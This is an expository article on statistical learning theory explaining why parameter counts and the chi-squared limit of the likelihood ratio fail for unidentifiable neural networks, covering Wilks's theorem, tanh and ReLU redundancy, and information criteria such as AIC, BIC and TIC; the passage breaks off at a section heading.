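# Why parameter counts fail as generalisation measures in neural networks: identifiability and the chi-squared limit of the likelihood ratio

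## Likelihood, generalisation and identifiability in a neural network

A generalisation measure is a number used to predict how much worse a trained model will do on new data than on its training data. The simplest is the parameter count, d, which is the number of adjustable weights in the model. Classical statistics gives a reason to use it. If a model with d parameters contains the true distribution and meets certain conditions, its best fit matches the training data better than the true distribution does, by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Several common penalties on large models are based on this result. Neural networks often violate one of the conditions, identifiability, which requires different parameter values to give different distributions. A network with more hidden units than its task needs can represent the same function in infinitely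 many ways, so the chi-squared result is no longer justified.

### A network as a statistical model

A neural network with weights θ computes a function f(x; θ) of its input x. Adding noise to the output turns the network into a statistical model. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) defines the output as y = f(x; θ) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance one and the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Each θ then gives a probability density p(y | x, θ). Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* allows a wider choice of noise, which also covers binary classification.

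The likelihood of θ is the joint probability density that θ gives to the n training examples, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes it largest. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood equals a constant minus half the sum of squared errors, so maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares.

Take the loss on one example to be −log p(y | x, θ). The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Two quantities measure its two sides, and both use the truth as a baseline:

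- The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the log-likelihood of the best fit minus twice that of the true distribution. Divided by 2n, it is the margin by which the fit beats the truth on the training data. A statistic of 10 with 1,000 examples means a margin of 0.005 per example.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence, K(θ), is the average extra loss of θ on new data compared with the truth. It is zero only when θ gives the true distribution. With the Gaussian noise above, it equals half the mean squared difference between f(x; θ) and the true function.

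The Fisher information matrix, G(θ), describes how K behaves near the truth. It has d rows and d columns, and with Gaussian noise its entries are averages, over inputs, of products of two partial derivatives of f. If θ₀ is a true parameter and δ a small step away from it, then

K(θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ G(θ₀) δ.

If G is invertible, every small step away from θ₀ increases K in proportion to the square of the step, so K is shaped like a bowl near θ₀. If G is not invertible, K has no curvature at θ₀ in some directions. The rank of G is the number of independent directions with curvature, which equals the number of linearly independent functions among the d partial derivatives.

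The sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Its mean is d and its variance is 2d, so for d = 100 a typical value is 100 give or take 14. In a regular model (one whose true parameter is isolated and has an invertible Fisher information matrix), the likelihood ratio statistic approaches this distribution as the sample size n grows, with roughly one squared normal for each direction in which the parameters can adjust to fit noise.

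### Identifiability, and two meanings of "overparameterised"

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. It is singular if its true parameters are not isolated or its Fisher information matrix is not invertible at the true parameters, and regular otherwise. The same network architecture can be regular for one task and singular for another, because regularity also depends on the true function.

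"Overparameterised" can mean that a network has more hidden units than it needs to represent the true function, or that it has more parameters than training examples. Neither condition implies the other. A network with two hidden units and seven weights, trained on a million examples, has a spare unit if the true function needs only one, but it has far fewer parameters than examples. A network with a million weights and a thousand training examples may need every unit to represent the true function.

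*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) points out that when parameters outnumber examples, the number of independent ways in which a small change of weights can alter the training predictions is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. The remaining directions in weight space look redundant on the training set, even if each of them matters for other inputs. More examples remove this apparent redundancy, but not the redundancy of a spare unit, where different weight settings give the same output for every possible input.

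### Three kinds of redundancy

**Swaps and sign flips.** Take one hidden layer of H units, each of which applies tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Exchanging two units along with all their weights does not change the network's function. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change it either, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Together these operations give 2ᴴ × H! copies of a weight setting, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) shows that when no unit is redundant, the copies are all separate points and the operations preserve distances between weight settings. Every fit near one copy therefore has an equivalent near each of the others, with the same likelihood. The likelihood ratio statistic is the same as if there were only one copy,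 so the local theory still applies.

**Rescaling.** A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is again a weighted sum plus a bias. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number r and dividing its outgoing weights by r leaves the network's output unchanged. The equivalent parameter settings therefore form a continuous curve, and the Fisher information matrix has a null direction for each hidden unit at every point in weight space. Strictly speaking, this makes the model singular. Usually this can be corrected by fixing the scale of each unit, for instance by giving its incoming weights length one, and counting the remaining parameters. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters, and rescaling removes only 100 of them, about an eighth of one per cent, which is too small a correction to justify abandoning parameter counts.

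In a tanh network, the Fisher information matrix has full rank at almost every weight setting. It loses rank at the settings that represent a function that fewer units could represent. If the true function is one of these, the parameter count exceeds the rank at the true weight settings, which is where the classical argument uses the count. Subtracting a fixed number from the count doesn't correct this, because the loss of rank depends on the true function and varies among the many weight settings that represent it.

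### Two tanh units where one would do

The smallest network that shows this has one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x + c₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + c₂) + s.

The network has seven parameters. Suppose that the true function is v₀ tanh(w₀x), with v₀ and w₀ both nonzero, so that one unit suffices. For this example, Fukumizu gives two families of true parameters, one in which the second unit has no effect on the output and one in which both units compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) derives the complete set of equivalent parameters for any tanh network with one hidden layer. This adds a third family, in which the second unit outputs a constant that the output bias s cancels.

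| The spare unit is | Weights that give the true function | Dimension of the family | Rank of the Fisher matrix (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | v₁ = v₀, w₁ = w₀, c₁ = 0, s = 0, v₂ = 0; any w₂ and c₂ | 2 | 5 |
| a duplicate | w₁ = w₂ = w₀, c₁ = c₂ = 0, s = 0, v₁ + v₂ = v₀ | 1 | 4 |
| constant | v₁ = v₀, w₁ = w₀, c₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, s = −v₂ tanh(c₂); any v₂ and c₂ | 2 | 5 |

Each family also has swapped and flipped copies. The rank is the number of linearly independent derivatives of f with respect to the seven weights at a typical point of the family. For example, a silent unit has v₂ = 0, so the derivatives with respect to w₂ and c₂ vanish because both contain the factor v₂, and the rank is five.

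The row for duplicates differs from the others because the matrix has three null directions although the family is only a line. One direction runs along the line and moves outgoing weight from one unit to the other. Another raises w₁ slightly and lowers w₂ so that the first-order effects on the output cancel. The function then changes only in proportion to the square of the step, so the divergence K grows with the fourth power of the step rather than its square. Changing the biases c₁ and c₂ in the same way gives the third direction. Knowing the dimension of every family of true parameters is therefore not enough to determine how K behaves nearby.

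The line of duplicates also meets the silent family where v₂ = 0. Moving along the line to v₁ = 0 gives a network in which the two units have exchanged roles. The spare unit therefore connects the swapped copies, which would otherwise be isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that whenever a network has a redundant unit, a path of straight segments connects any two weight settings with the same function, and the function stays the same along the path. If half the units would suffice, as here, seven segments are enough.

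### The product model

An even smaller model keeps the crossing of the families and drops everything else:

y = abx + ε,

with two parameters a and b, one input x, Gaussian noise ε of variance one, and a true product ab = 0. It is a simplified relative of the single tanh unit v tanh(w·x) that Amari and colleagues study, which is singular wherever v or w is zero. Here a plain straight line replaces tanh.

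The true parameters are the points with a = 0 or b = 0, which form the two axes of the plane. The divergence is K = ½ E(x²) a²b², where E(x²) is the mean square of the input. The Fisher information matrix is E(x²) times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). It has rank one everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero.

The product model also has a rescaling redundancy, because multiplying a by r and dividing b by r leaves the function unchanged. If the true slope were 2, the true parameters would form a smooth hyperbola, and subtracting one from the parameter count would correct for the redundancy. When the true slope is zero, the hyperbola becomes a cross. Near the centre of the cross, no single coordinate describes the departure from the truth, because leaving the cross requires changing a and b together. Yet the model can represent only straight lines through the origin, which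 form a one-parameter family. This makes it a convenient test case for separating the effects of the set of functions from the effects of how the weights describe that set.

### When is a tanh network identifiable?

Identifiability is fully characterised for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. In 1992 Sussmann called such a network irreducible if it meets three conditions, which Bioli and colleagues restate: no unit has incoming weights that are all zero, no unit has outgoing weights that are all zero, and no two units share the same incoming weights and bias up to a sign. These conditions exclude exactly the constant, silent and duplicate units of the example. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks with the same function have the same number of units and differ only by swaps and sign flips. Fukumizu showed in 1996 that the Fisher information matrix is invertible if and only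 if the network is irreducible.

Together, the two theorems mean that a tanh network with one hidden layer is regular, apart from equivalent copies made by reordering hidden units or flipping the signs of their weights, exactly when no network with fewer hidden units can represent the true function.

Bioli and colleagues prove that if a sequence of networks converges as functions to an irreducible network with the same number of units, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. An irreducible network's function therefore cannot be approximated ever more closely by networks of the same size whose weights grow to infinity. This can happen with other functions, and there are known sequences in which the weights grow to infinity while the networks converge to the zero function. The boundedness result also holds for the logistic sigmoid, the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

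The analysis depends on where the true parameters lie, and if the true function needs fewer units than the network has, all of them are reducible. This holds even though reducible weight settings have zero volume, so that a network with random weights will almost surely not be reducible. Exact redundancy is an idealisation, since no real task has a true function that a smaller tanh network represents exactly. But Amari and colleagues stress that the analysis is also difficult when the truth is only close to a singular point. With a finite sample, a unit whose contribution is smaller than the noise in the estimates is hard to distinguish from a spare one.

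### Deep ReLU networks

ReLU networks are more complicated because a unit can be inactive over a whole region of inputs. Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension at a weight setting as the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can change the function. They proved in 2022 that it is less than d by at least the number of hidden units, because rescaling removes one dimension per hidden unit. The gap can be much larger. Their example is a seven-parameter network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on the output as well. In one region of weight space, the function's two bends, two slopes and vertical offset can all vary freely, so the functional dimension is 5. In another region, only one bend and one slope can vary, so it is 2.

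Both regions have positive volume, whereas a random draw would never hit the reducible settings of a tanh network. Some redundancy in ReLU networks is present at initialisation. Grigsby and colleagues calculate that with random weights distributed symmetrically around zero, a unit beyond the first hidden layer is permanently inactive with probability at least 1/2^(m+1), where m is the number of units that feed it. The bound is one in eight for m = 2 and one in 2,048 for m = 10.

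For networks with one hidden layer, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) shows that swaps and rescaling are the only symmetries on a dense set of weight settings, meaning that every setting has members of this set arbitrarily close by. Apart from plainly redundant units, the only other source of equivalent weights is the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which allows several units to reverse direction at once if the leftover linear terms cancel. In Ramakrishnan's example with three units, the reversal jumps between separate settings, so it adds equivalent settings but removes no dimensions.

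*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that if the input and every hidden layer of a deep ReLU network have width at least two, there is a region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to swapping and rescaling hidden units. The largest functional dimension of such an architecture is therefore exactly the parameter count minus the number of hidden units. This corrected count is the highest possible, because rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden unit.

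However, the "most" in their title refers to architectures. The theorem guarantees that a region exists, but does not establish how large it is or whether training ends up there. In earlier experiments with random initial weights, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated that the probability of having no symmetries beyond swaps and rescaling falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as they get wider.

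Grillo and Montúfar also show that Sussmann's equivalence fails for deep ReLU networks. If two units in the last hidden layer are active on every input that reaches them, they act as a linear block, and one can trade weights between them without changing the output. They construct whole regions of weight space in which this removes two further dimensions although no unit can be removed. So a ReLU network can be unidentifiable, beyond rescaling, without having a spare unit in the sense used for tanh networks.

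### Does unidentifiability set networks apart?

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, connect a lack of identifiability, which statisticians usually treat as a defect, to a strength of neural networks. They prove two theorems about the best possible fit to a whole distribution, not about finite samples or training.

The first theorem is that if the average of an outcome Y depends on an input X, however weakly, the best-fitting network always has a smaller mean squared error than the best constant prediction. One hidden layer and a linear output are enough. Sigmoid-like units require X to have a density, while ReLU networks need at least two units in the last hidden layer. The first step of the proof is to find a half-space of inputs whose indicator (1 inside, 0 outside) correlates with Y. A network can approximate this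 indicator arbitrarily closely, and scale and shift it, so it captures at least this part of the relationship between X and Y.

The second theorem is a partial converse for smooth models with d parameters. Suppose that some parameter θ₀ gives a constant function, that the Fisher information matrix is invertible there, and that any parameter whose function is close to this constant is close to θ₀. Under mild further conditions (sufficiently bounded second derivatives and more than d + 1 possible values of X), there is a non-constant relationship for which the model's best fit is still the constant. The proof builds this relationship from a small function of X that is uncorrelated with all d partial derivatives of the model at θ₀. To first order, no change in the parameters then brings the model closer to the relationship, and the second-order effects are too small to make up for this.

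Their illustration compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx) with σ the logistic sigmoid, to the network γ + δσ(α + βx). Let X be standard normal and let the probability that Y = 1 be ½ plus a small, bounded, symmetric function of x with mean zero. The best logistic fit is the constant ½. The network fits better with just two more parameters, but those parameters also make the model non-identifiable when the true probability is constant. If that constant is ½, for example, setting δ = 0 and γ = ½ gives the correct probability whatever α and β are, so the hidden unit is spare in the sense used above.

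The paper is right to claim only that its results "suggest" that unidentifiability distinguishes networks, since other models are unidentifiable too. Fukumizu lists mixture models, hidden Markov models and several other standard statistical models. A smooth model that meets the mild conditions must be unidentifiable at its constant functions if it is always to detect some relationship, but unidentifiability there is not enough. For example, in the product model y = abx + ε, infinitely many pairs (a, b) give the same flat line. But if X is standard normal and Y = X² − 1, the best straight line through the origin is flat, so the model finds no relationship.

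## The classical proof: how the chi-squared limit leads to counting parameters

Statisticians call the chi-squared law for the likelihood ratio statistic Wilks's theorem. Wilks (1938) published it in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*, and Chernoff (1954) gave another proof in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*. The argument approximates the log-likelihood near the true parameter by a quadratic function with a single peak. Noise in the training data moves the peak away from the true parameter, and the height of the peak above the log-likelihood at the true parameter follows a chi-squared law. The same displacement lowers the log-likelihood on new data by as much as it raised it on the training data, so the theorem also has consequences for generalisation.

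Suppose n independent training examples come from p(y | x, θ₀), and d stays fixed while n grows. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the training data, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, and W = 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)] the likelihood ratio statistic.

### Wilks's theorem, step by step

The proof first needs the maximum likelihood estimate to converge to the true parameter θ₀. For any fixed θ, the law of large numbers makes [ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ(θ)]/n converge to the divergence K(θ). Identifiability guarantees that K(θ) is positive for every θ other than θ₀. The lecture chapter *Efficient Likelihood Estimation and Related Tests* gives Abraham Wald's 1949 proof that the estimate then converges. If the parameter space is closed and bounded, K has a positive minimum over all θ at a distance of at least ρ from θ₀. For large n, every such θ therefore has a lower likelihood than θ₀. The maximum likelihood estimate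 never has a lower likelihood than θ₀, so it must lie within ρ of θ₀.

Wald's proof also needs an upper bound on how much higher the log-likelihood of one example can be under θ than under θ₀. The bound can depend on the example, but it must have a finite mean and be the same for all θ. A mixture of two normal distributions violates this condition if one of them has a free mean and variance. Centring that component on a single data point and shrinking its variance to zero sends the likelihood to infinity. The likelihood still has a local maximum near θ₀, and the rest of the proof applies to it.

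Once θ̂ is close to θ₀, only the shape of the log-likelihood near θ₀ matters. Let θ = θ₀ + t/√n. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ₀ + t/√n) − ℓ(θ₀) ≈ tᵀZ − ½ tᵀGt,

where Z is 1/√n times the gradient of ℓ at θ₀, a vector known as the score, and G is the Fisher information matrix at θ₀. The second term comes from the law of large numbers, by which the average matrix of second derivatives converges to −G. This step uses smoothness. The textbook condition is that log p has three derivatives in θ and that the third has a bound with finite mean. *Efficiency of maximum likelihood estimators* (2003) derives the normal limit of θ̂ from one continuous derivative and some conditions on its averages. ReLU networks lack even that, because their output has kinks as a function of the weights, so they need a version of the argument with weaker conditions.

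At θ₀, the gradient for a single example has mean zero and covariance G, provided that the model contains the true distribution and the set of possible outcomes does not depend on θ. By the central limit theorem, Z therefore approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance G.

The last step is to maximise the quadratic function. Completing the square gives

tᵀZ − ½ tᵀGt = ½ ZᵀG⁻¹Z − ½ (t − G⁻¹Z)ᵀ G (t − G⁻¹Z).

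This is where G has to be invertible. The peak is at t = G⁻¹Z, so θ̂ ≈ θ₀ + G⁻¹Z/√n and W ≈ ZᵀG⁻¹Z. Now write Z = G^(1/2)u, where u is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. The two factors of G^(1/2) cancel G⁻¹, which leaves

W ≈ u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²,

a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom.

The parameters can reach the peak only if they can move in every direction from θ₀, so θ₀ must not lie on a boundary of the parameter space. Chernoff showed that if the hypothesis restricts θ to one side of a smooth surface and θ₀ lies on that surface, the statistic is zero half the time and behaves like a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom the other half, depending on which way noise shifts the estimate.

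Because G cancels, a weight with a tiny effect on the output contributes as much to W as a weight with a large effect, so long as its effect is independent of the others. This is why the result is a count of parameters. The estimate of a weakly determined weight has a larger error, which offsets the weight's small effect, and n has to be large enough for the quadratic approximation to hold over an error of that size. If a hidden unit is almost redundant, the required n can be enormous.

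If a tanh network has a spare unit, the proof fails in two places. Wald's argument shows only that θ̂ is near the set of true parameters, not near any particular point in it, and G is not invertible anywhere on that set. Duchi, Rajanala and Xu (2019), in *Lecture 6*, prove Wilks's theorem in half a page by assuming that θ̂ is consistent and asymptotically normal. Both assumptions fail for a network with spare units.

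### Comparing nested models

Wilks's theorem also covers comparisons between two models. Suppose that the smaller model is a smooth k-dimensional subset of the larger one and contains θ₀. *A likelihood ratio test for nested composite hypotheses* (2003) proves that twice the difference between their maximised log-likelihoods approaches a chi-squared distribution with d − k degrees of freedom. The proof changes coordinates so that G becomes the identity and the smaller model consists of the points whose last d − k coordinates are zero. Twice the log-likelihood gain over the truth then approaches u₁² + … + u_d² for the larger model and u₁² + … + u_k² for the smaller one, so the difference is a sum of d − k squares. For normal distributions with unknown means and a known covariance matrix, the statistic has exactly this chi-squared distribution at every n. If the smaller model is false, the statistic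 grows in proportion to n.

In a network that needs all its units, this gives a valid test of whether a single weight is zero. The test has one degree of freedom, and a statistic above 3.84 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. The theorem does not justify the same kind of test for whether a hidden unit is needed. If the second unit of the seven-parameter tanh network is unnecessary, the larger network is singular at the truth, so the theorem's conditions fail exactly when the hypothesis under test is true. The unit adds three parameters, v₂, w₂ and c₂, but the theorem does not support using three degrees of freedom.

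### From training fit to generalisation

On the training data, θ̂ beats the truth by W/(2n) per example. On new data it does worse than the truth by K(θ̂), and the quadratic approximation of K gives

K(θ̂) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ G (θ̂ − θ₀) ≈ ZᵀG⁻¹Z/(2n) ≈ W/(2n).

The gain and the loss are thus the same random quantity. W has mean d, so on average the fit gains d/2 on the total training log-likelihood and loses d/2 on n new examples. The generalisation gap is W/n plus the difference between the truth's own average loss on new data and on the training data. This last term has mean zero, so the expected gap is d/n per example. (Taking means requires slightly more than Wilks's theorem, because rare and very large values can shift a mean without affecting the limit distribution.)

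With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the statistic has mean 10 and a 95th percentile of 18.3. The fit beats the truth by 0.005 nats per training example, on average, and does worse by 0.005 on new ones, which makes an expected gap of 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

The gap on one training set can differ a lot from the expected gap. With Gaussian noise of variance one, the true model's average loss over 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.022, more than twice the expected gap. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, point out that this random variation, of order 1/√n, dominates the correction of order 1/n. All models in a nested series share the variation, so it cancels when they are compared. It may not cancel between two unrelated architectures, and a criterion based on d/n can then rank them wrongly. Murata and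 colleagues credit the observation to Takeuchi in 1976 and add that many people who apply such criteria don't know it.

Now take d = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000, which is a small image classifier by current standards. The formula predicts a gap of 20 nats. The test loss can be that large, since a confident wrong answer can have any loss, but the training half of the prediction is impossible with ten classes. It requires the fitted model's training loss to be 10 nats per example lower than that of the true distribution. The true distribution's expected loss is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which is the loss from guessing uniformly, and no classifier can have a loss below zero. The mean of W is therefore at most 2 × 50,000 × 2.3, or about 230,000, far below the predicted 1,000,000.

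This contradiction would arise even if the network needed every weight, because Wilks's theorem holds d fixed while n grows. *Efficient Likelihood Estimation and Related Tests* uses an example by Neyman and Scott to show what can go wrong when the number of parameters grows with n. Each of n pairs of measurements has its own unknown mean, and all measurements share an unknown variance σ², so there are n + 1 parameters for 2n measurements. As n grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance converges to σ²/2 instead of σ².

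### AIC and a high-probability bound

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) follows directly from the expected gap. The average training loss is −ℓ(θ̂)/n, and adding d/n gives an estimate of the loss on new data. Multiplying by 2n puts it in the usual form,

AIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2d.

One chooses the model with the lowest AIC. AIC uses only the mean of W, but the full distribution of W determines how often this choice is wrong. If a larger model adds one unnecessary parameter, it has the lower AIC whenever the nested statistic exceeds 2. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, and more data does not reduce this rate.

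*Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models* (Rahmouni, 2026) also gives a small-sample version of AIC, which adds 2d(d + 1)/(n − d − 1). With d = 10 and n = 1,000, this adds about 0.2 to a penalty of 20. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the denominator is negative and the total penalty is about −105,000, so the formula would improve the model's score because of its size. The correction works when n is only moderately larger than d, but it is meaningless when d exceeds n.

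A bound that holds with high probability needs the upper tail of the chi-squared distribution. For 0 < τ < ½, the mean of exp(τW) is (1 − 2τ)^(−d/2). Markov's inequality then gives

P(W ≥ w) ≤ exp(−τw) (1 − 2τ)^(−d/2).

Using −½ log(1 − 2τ) ≤ τ + τ²/(1 − 2τ) and setting τ = √s/(√d + 2√s) turns this into

P(W ≥ d + 2√(ds) + 2s) ≤ e^(−s), for any s > 0.

So with probability at least 1 − e^(−s), the estimate's excess loss on new data is at most about (d + 2√(ds) + 2s)/(2n). For d = 10 and s = 3 (a probability of 95%), the bound on W is 27, while the exact 95th percentile is 18.3. With n = 1,000, the excess loss is then at most about 0.0135 nats. When d is large, the first term dominates, so the bound is again roughly the parameter count divided by 2n.

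The probability here is approximate because the chi-squared law is a limit as the sample size n grows, whereas the distribution-free bounds of learning theory hold at every n.

### BIC uses the expansion, not the theorem

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a different aim. It approximates the probability of the training data under the whole model, averaged over a prior density π(θ):

M = ∫ exp(ℓ(θ)) π(θ) dθ.

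For large n the integrand is concentrated near θ̂. There, ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ G (θ − θ̂), which is the quadratic expansion from Wilks's theorem, centred on the estimate. Replacing the integral with that of the resulting Gaussian is the Laplace approximation, and it gives

−log M ≈ −ℓ(θ̂) + (d/2) log n − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det G − log π(θ̂).

Dropping the last three terms, which do not grow with n, and multiplying by two gives BIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + d log n. The term (d/2) log n arises because the data narrow each parameter to a range of width proportional to 1/√n, which adds ½ log n per parameter. The derivation does not use a chi-squared distribution.

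The derivation of BIC still needs an invertible G. In a null direction the integrand does not narrow at the rate 1/√n, and det G is zero, so the term ½ log det G is minus infinity. A spare unit therefore invalidates AIC and BIC for related but distinct reasons. AIC depends on how far the maximum log-likelihood can exceed the log-likelihood at the truth, whereas BIC depends on the volume of parameters that fit almost as well as the maximum.

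Wilks's theorem helps explain how BIC behaves when comparing regular models. If the larger model has one unnecessary parameter, BIC prefers it only when the nested statistic exceeds log n. For n = 1,000 this threshold is 6.9, and the probability of exceeding it is below 1%. This probability falls to zero as n grows. If the extra parameter is necessary, the statistic grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds log n. Rahmouni therefore describes BIC as a criterion for identifying a model and AIC as one for prediction, and stresses that BIC finds the true model reliably only if it is among the candidates and the models are regular.

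### When the model is wrong but regular

No network represents a real task exactly. Suppose instead that a single parameter θ* gives the lowest expected loss, and that the expected loss has an invertible matrix of second derivatives there, H. Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradient of the loss on one example at θ*. If the model is true and the loss is −log p, both matrices equal the Fisher information matrix. Otherwise they can differ, and the proof has to keep them apart. Z now has covariance C, while the curvature of the quadratic function is H. The estimate's deviation from θ*, multiplied by √n, has the limiting covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹, and its advantage over θ* on the training data satisfies

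2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*)] ≈ ZᵀH⁻¹Z ≈ μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂² + … + μ_d u_d²,

where μ₁, …, μ_d are the eigenvalues of H⁻¹C. This is a weighted chi-squared law. Its mean is the sum of the weights, Tr(H⁻¹C), and this trace replaces d in the expected gap, which becomes Tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

For example, suppose a linear regression model assumes a noise variance of one but the true variance is σ². The gradients are then σ times as large as the model implies, so C = σ²H and the trace is σ²d. With ten parameters and a noise variance of four, the effective number of parameters is 40.

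Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) replaces d in AIC with the trace. The network information criterion (NIC) uses the same trace for any loss function, including one with a penalty on the weights. In *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari also analyse stochastic gradient descent with a small constant learning rate. Random fluctuations in the weights raise the expected training loss and the expected loss on new data by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change.

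Sources write these criteria on different scales and with different letters. Rahmouni uses −2 times the log-likelihood, while Murata and colleagues use the average loss, with G for the matrix called C here, Q for H and t for n. Dividing the first scale by 2n gives the second:

| Criterion | −2 log-likelihood scale | Loss per example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2d | training loss + d/n | regular model that contains the truth, at least approximately |
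| BIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + d log n | training loss + d log n/(2n) | regular model, smooth positive prior near θ̂ |
| TIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2 Tr(H⁻¹C) | training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n | isolated best parameter, invertible H |
| NIC | same as TIC if the loss is −log p | training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n | same as TIC, for any smooth loss |

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, AIC adds 0.010 nats to the training loss and BIC adds 0.035. Computing the trace is much harder than counting weights, because for a million weights H and C have 10¹² entries each. Tests of TIC on deep networks have therefore had to use small networks or approximations.

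### Neural-network researchers take up the criteria

In the early 1990s, researchers wanted to choose the number of hidden units from the training data alone, and the information criteria seemed to offer a way. Moody proposed an effective number of parameters in 1992, for networks trained with a penalty on the weights. Murata and colleagues show that their trace reduces to this number when the noise is additive. In linear regression with noise variance one, for example, adding a penalty (α/2)|θ|² to the loss raises the curvature along a given direction from a, the value set by the inputs, to a + α. The penalty hardly affects the gradient noise as long as it biases the fit only slightly, so the direction contributes a/(a + α) to the trace instead of one. This contribution falls from almost one to almost zero as the data determine the direction less well.

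Hagiwara, Toda and Usui argued in 1993 that AIC may not be valid for multilayer networks, because at some parameter values the network has spare units and reduces to a smaller one. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that H⁻¹ does not exist at those values, but expect that one can define the effective number of parameters as a limit when the parameters approach them. But if the true parameter approaches a singular point through regular ones, H and C remain equal along the way, so the trace is always d and its limit is also d. Taking the limit therefore gives the parameter count again, but doesn't establish that the quadratic expansion behind it still holds.

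Watanabe's *An Optimization Method of Layered Neural Networks* builds AIC and BIC into training. It minimises −2ℓ plus A times a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero weights, gradually sharpening the approximation until it becomes an exact count. A = 2 corresponds to AIC and A = log n to BIC. In one experiment, a network with ten hidden units learned from 1,000 noisy examples generated by a smaller network. AIC gave a mean squared error of 0.00339 on new data. An intermediate penalty of A = 5 recovered the true network and gave 0.00337. Noise alone accounts for 0.00333 of each error. When the true function lay outside the model family, AIC gave the best predictions. In an application to ultrasonic images, ordinary least squares kept 166 parameters, AIC 138 and BIC 57.

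Watanabe states that AIC has no derivation for a network with more hidden units than necessary, because the Fisher information matrix is degenerate. He argues that the method avoids the problem, since a network with a degenerate matrix would not minimise the criterion, so the selected network is regular. This is a good reason to trust the parameter count for the selected network, but it is less convincing for the selection itself. Discarding a spare unit depends on comparing the penalty with the improvement in fit that the unit achieves by fitting noise, and the classical theory does not give the size of that improvement. The experiments show that the penalties worked on these tasks, but not whether 2 per parameter was the right penalty for a spare unit.

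### A recent use: confidence intervals for network predictions

*Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (2023) uses Wilks's theorem for its original purpose, testing. Its method, DeepLR, constructs a confidence interval for a network's output at one chosen input. For each candidate value c, it compares the best fit overall with the best fit among networks whose output at that input is c. The interval contains every c for which the likelihood ratio statistic is at most 3.84. Computing exact constrained fits for many values of c would take too much computation, so DeepLR retrains the network twice, once to raise the output at the chosen input and once to lower it, while trying to preserve the other predictions. It then interpolates.

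DeepLR assumes a chi-squared limit with one degree of freedom, not d, because fixing one output imposes one constraint. The classical proof needs an invertible d × d matrix, but the theorem behind DeepLR needs only well-behaved curvature in a single direction that changes the chosen output. It still assumes that the network can represent the truth and that the estimate converges to a single θ₀ faster than n^(−1/4). A spare hidden unit violates the single-limit assumption, as it does in Wald's proof. The DeepLR paper acknowledges that it cannot prove that the assumptions hold in practice.

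In a regression example with 80 training points and a gap in the middle of the input range, the intervals widen inside the gap and become asymmetric where the fit is biased. When a network trained to tell zeros from ones is shown a handwritten 1 rotated by 90 degrees, the interval for the probability that the digit is a 1 runs from 0.05 to 1.00. These intervals are sensible for unfamiliar inputs, but they are weaker evidence for the chi-squared law, because an interval can widen in the right places and still contain the true value much more or less often than 95% of the time.

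## Proofs about maximum likelihood: what replaces the chi-squared limit

The classical proof expands the log-likelihood around a single true parameter and inverts the Fisher information matrix, but a network with spare units has no single true parameter and its matrix is not invertible. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1997), in *Testing in locally conic models, and application to mixture models*, solved both problems with a change of coordinates. They showed that the likelihood ratio statistic W is the largest of many squared normal variables, one for each direction in which the model can depart from the true distribution, instead of a sum of d squared normal variables. The size of this maximum depends on how many of the directions are nearly uncorrelated, which the parameter count does not determine. W can be smaller or larger than the chi-squared law predicts, or it can grow without limit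 as n grows.

### Distance and direction

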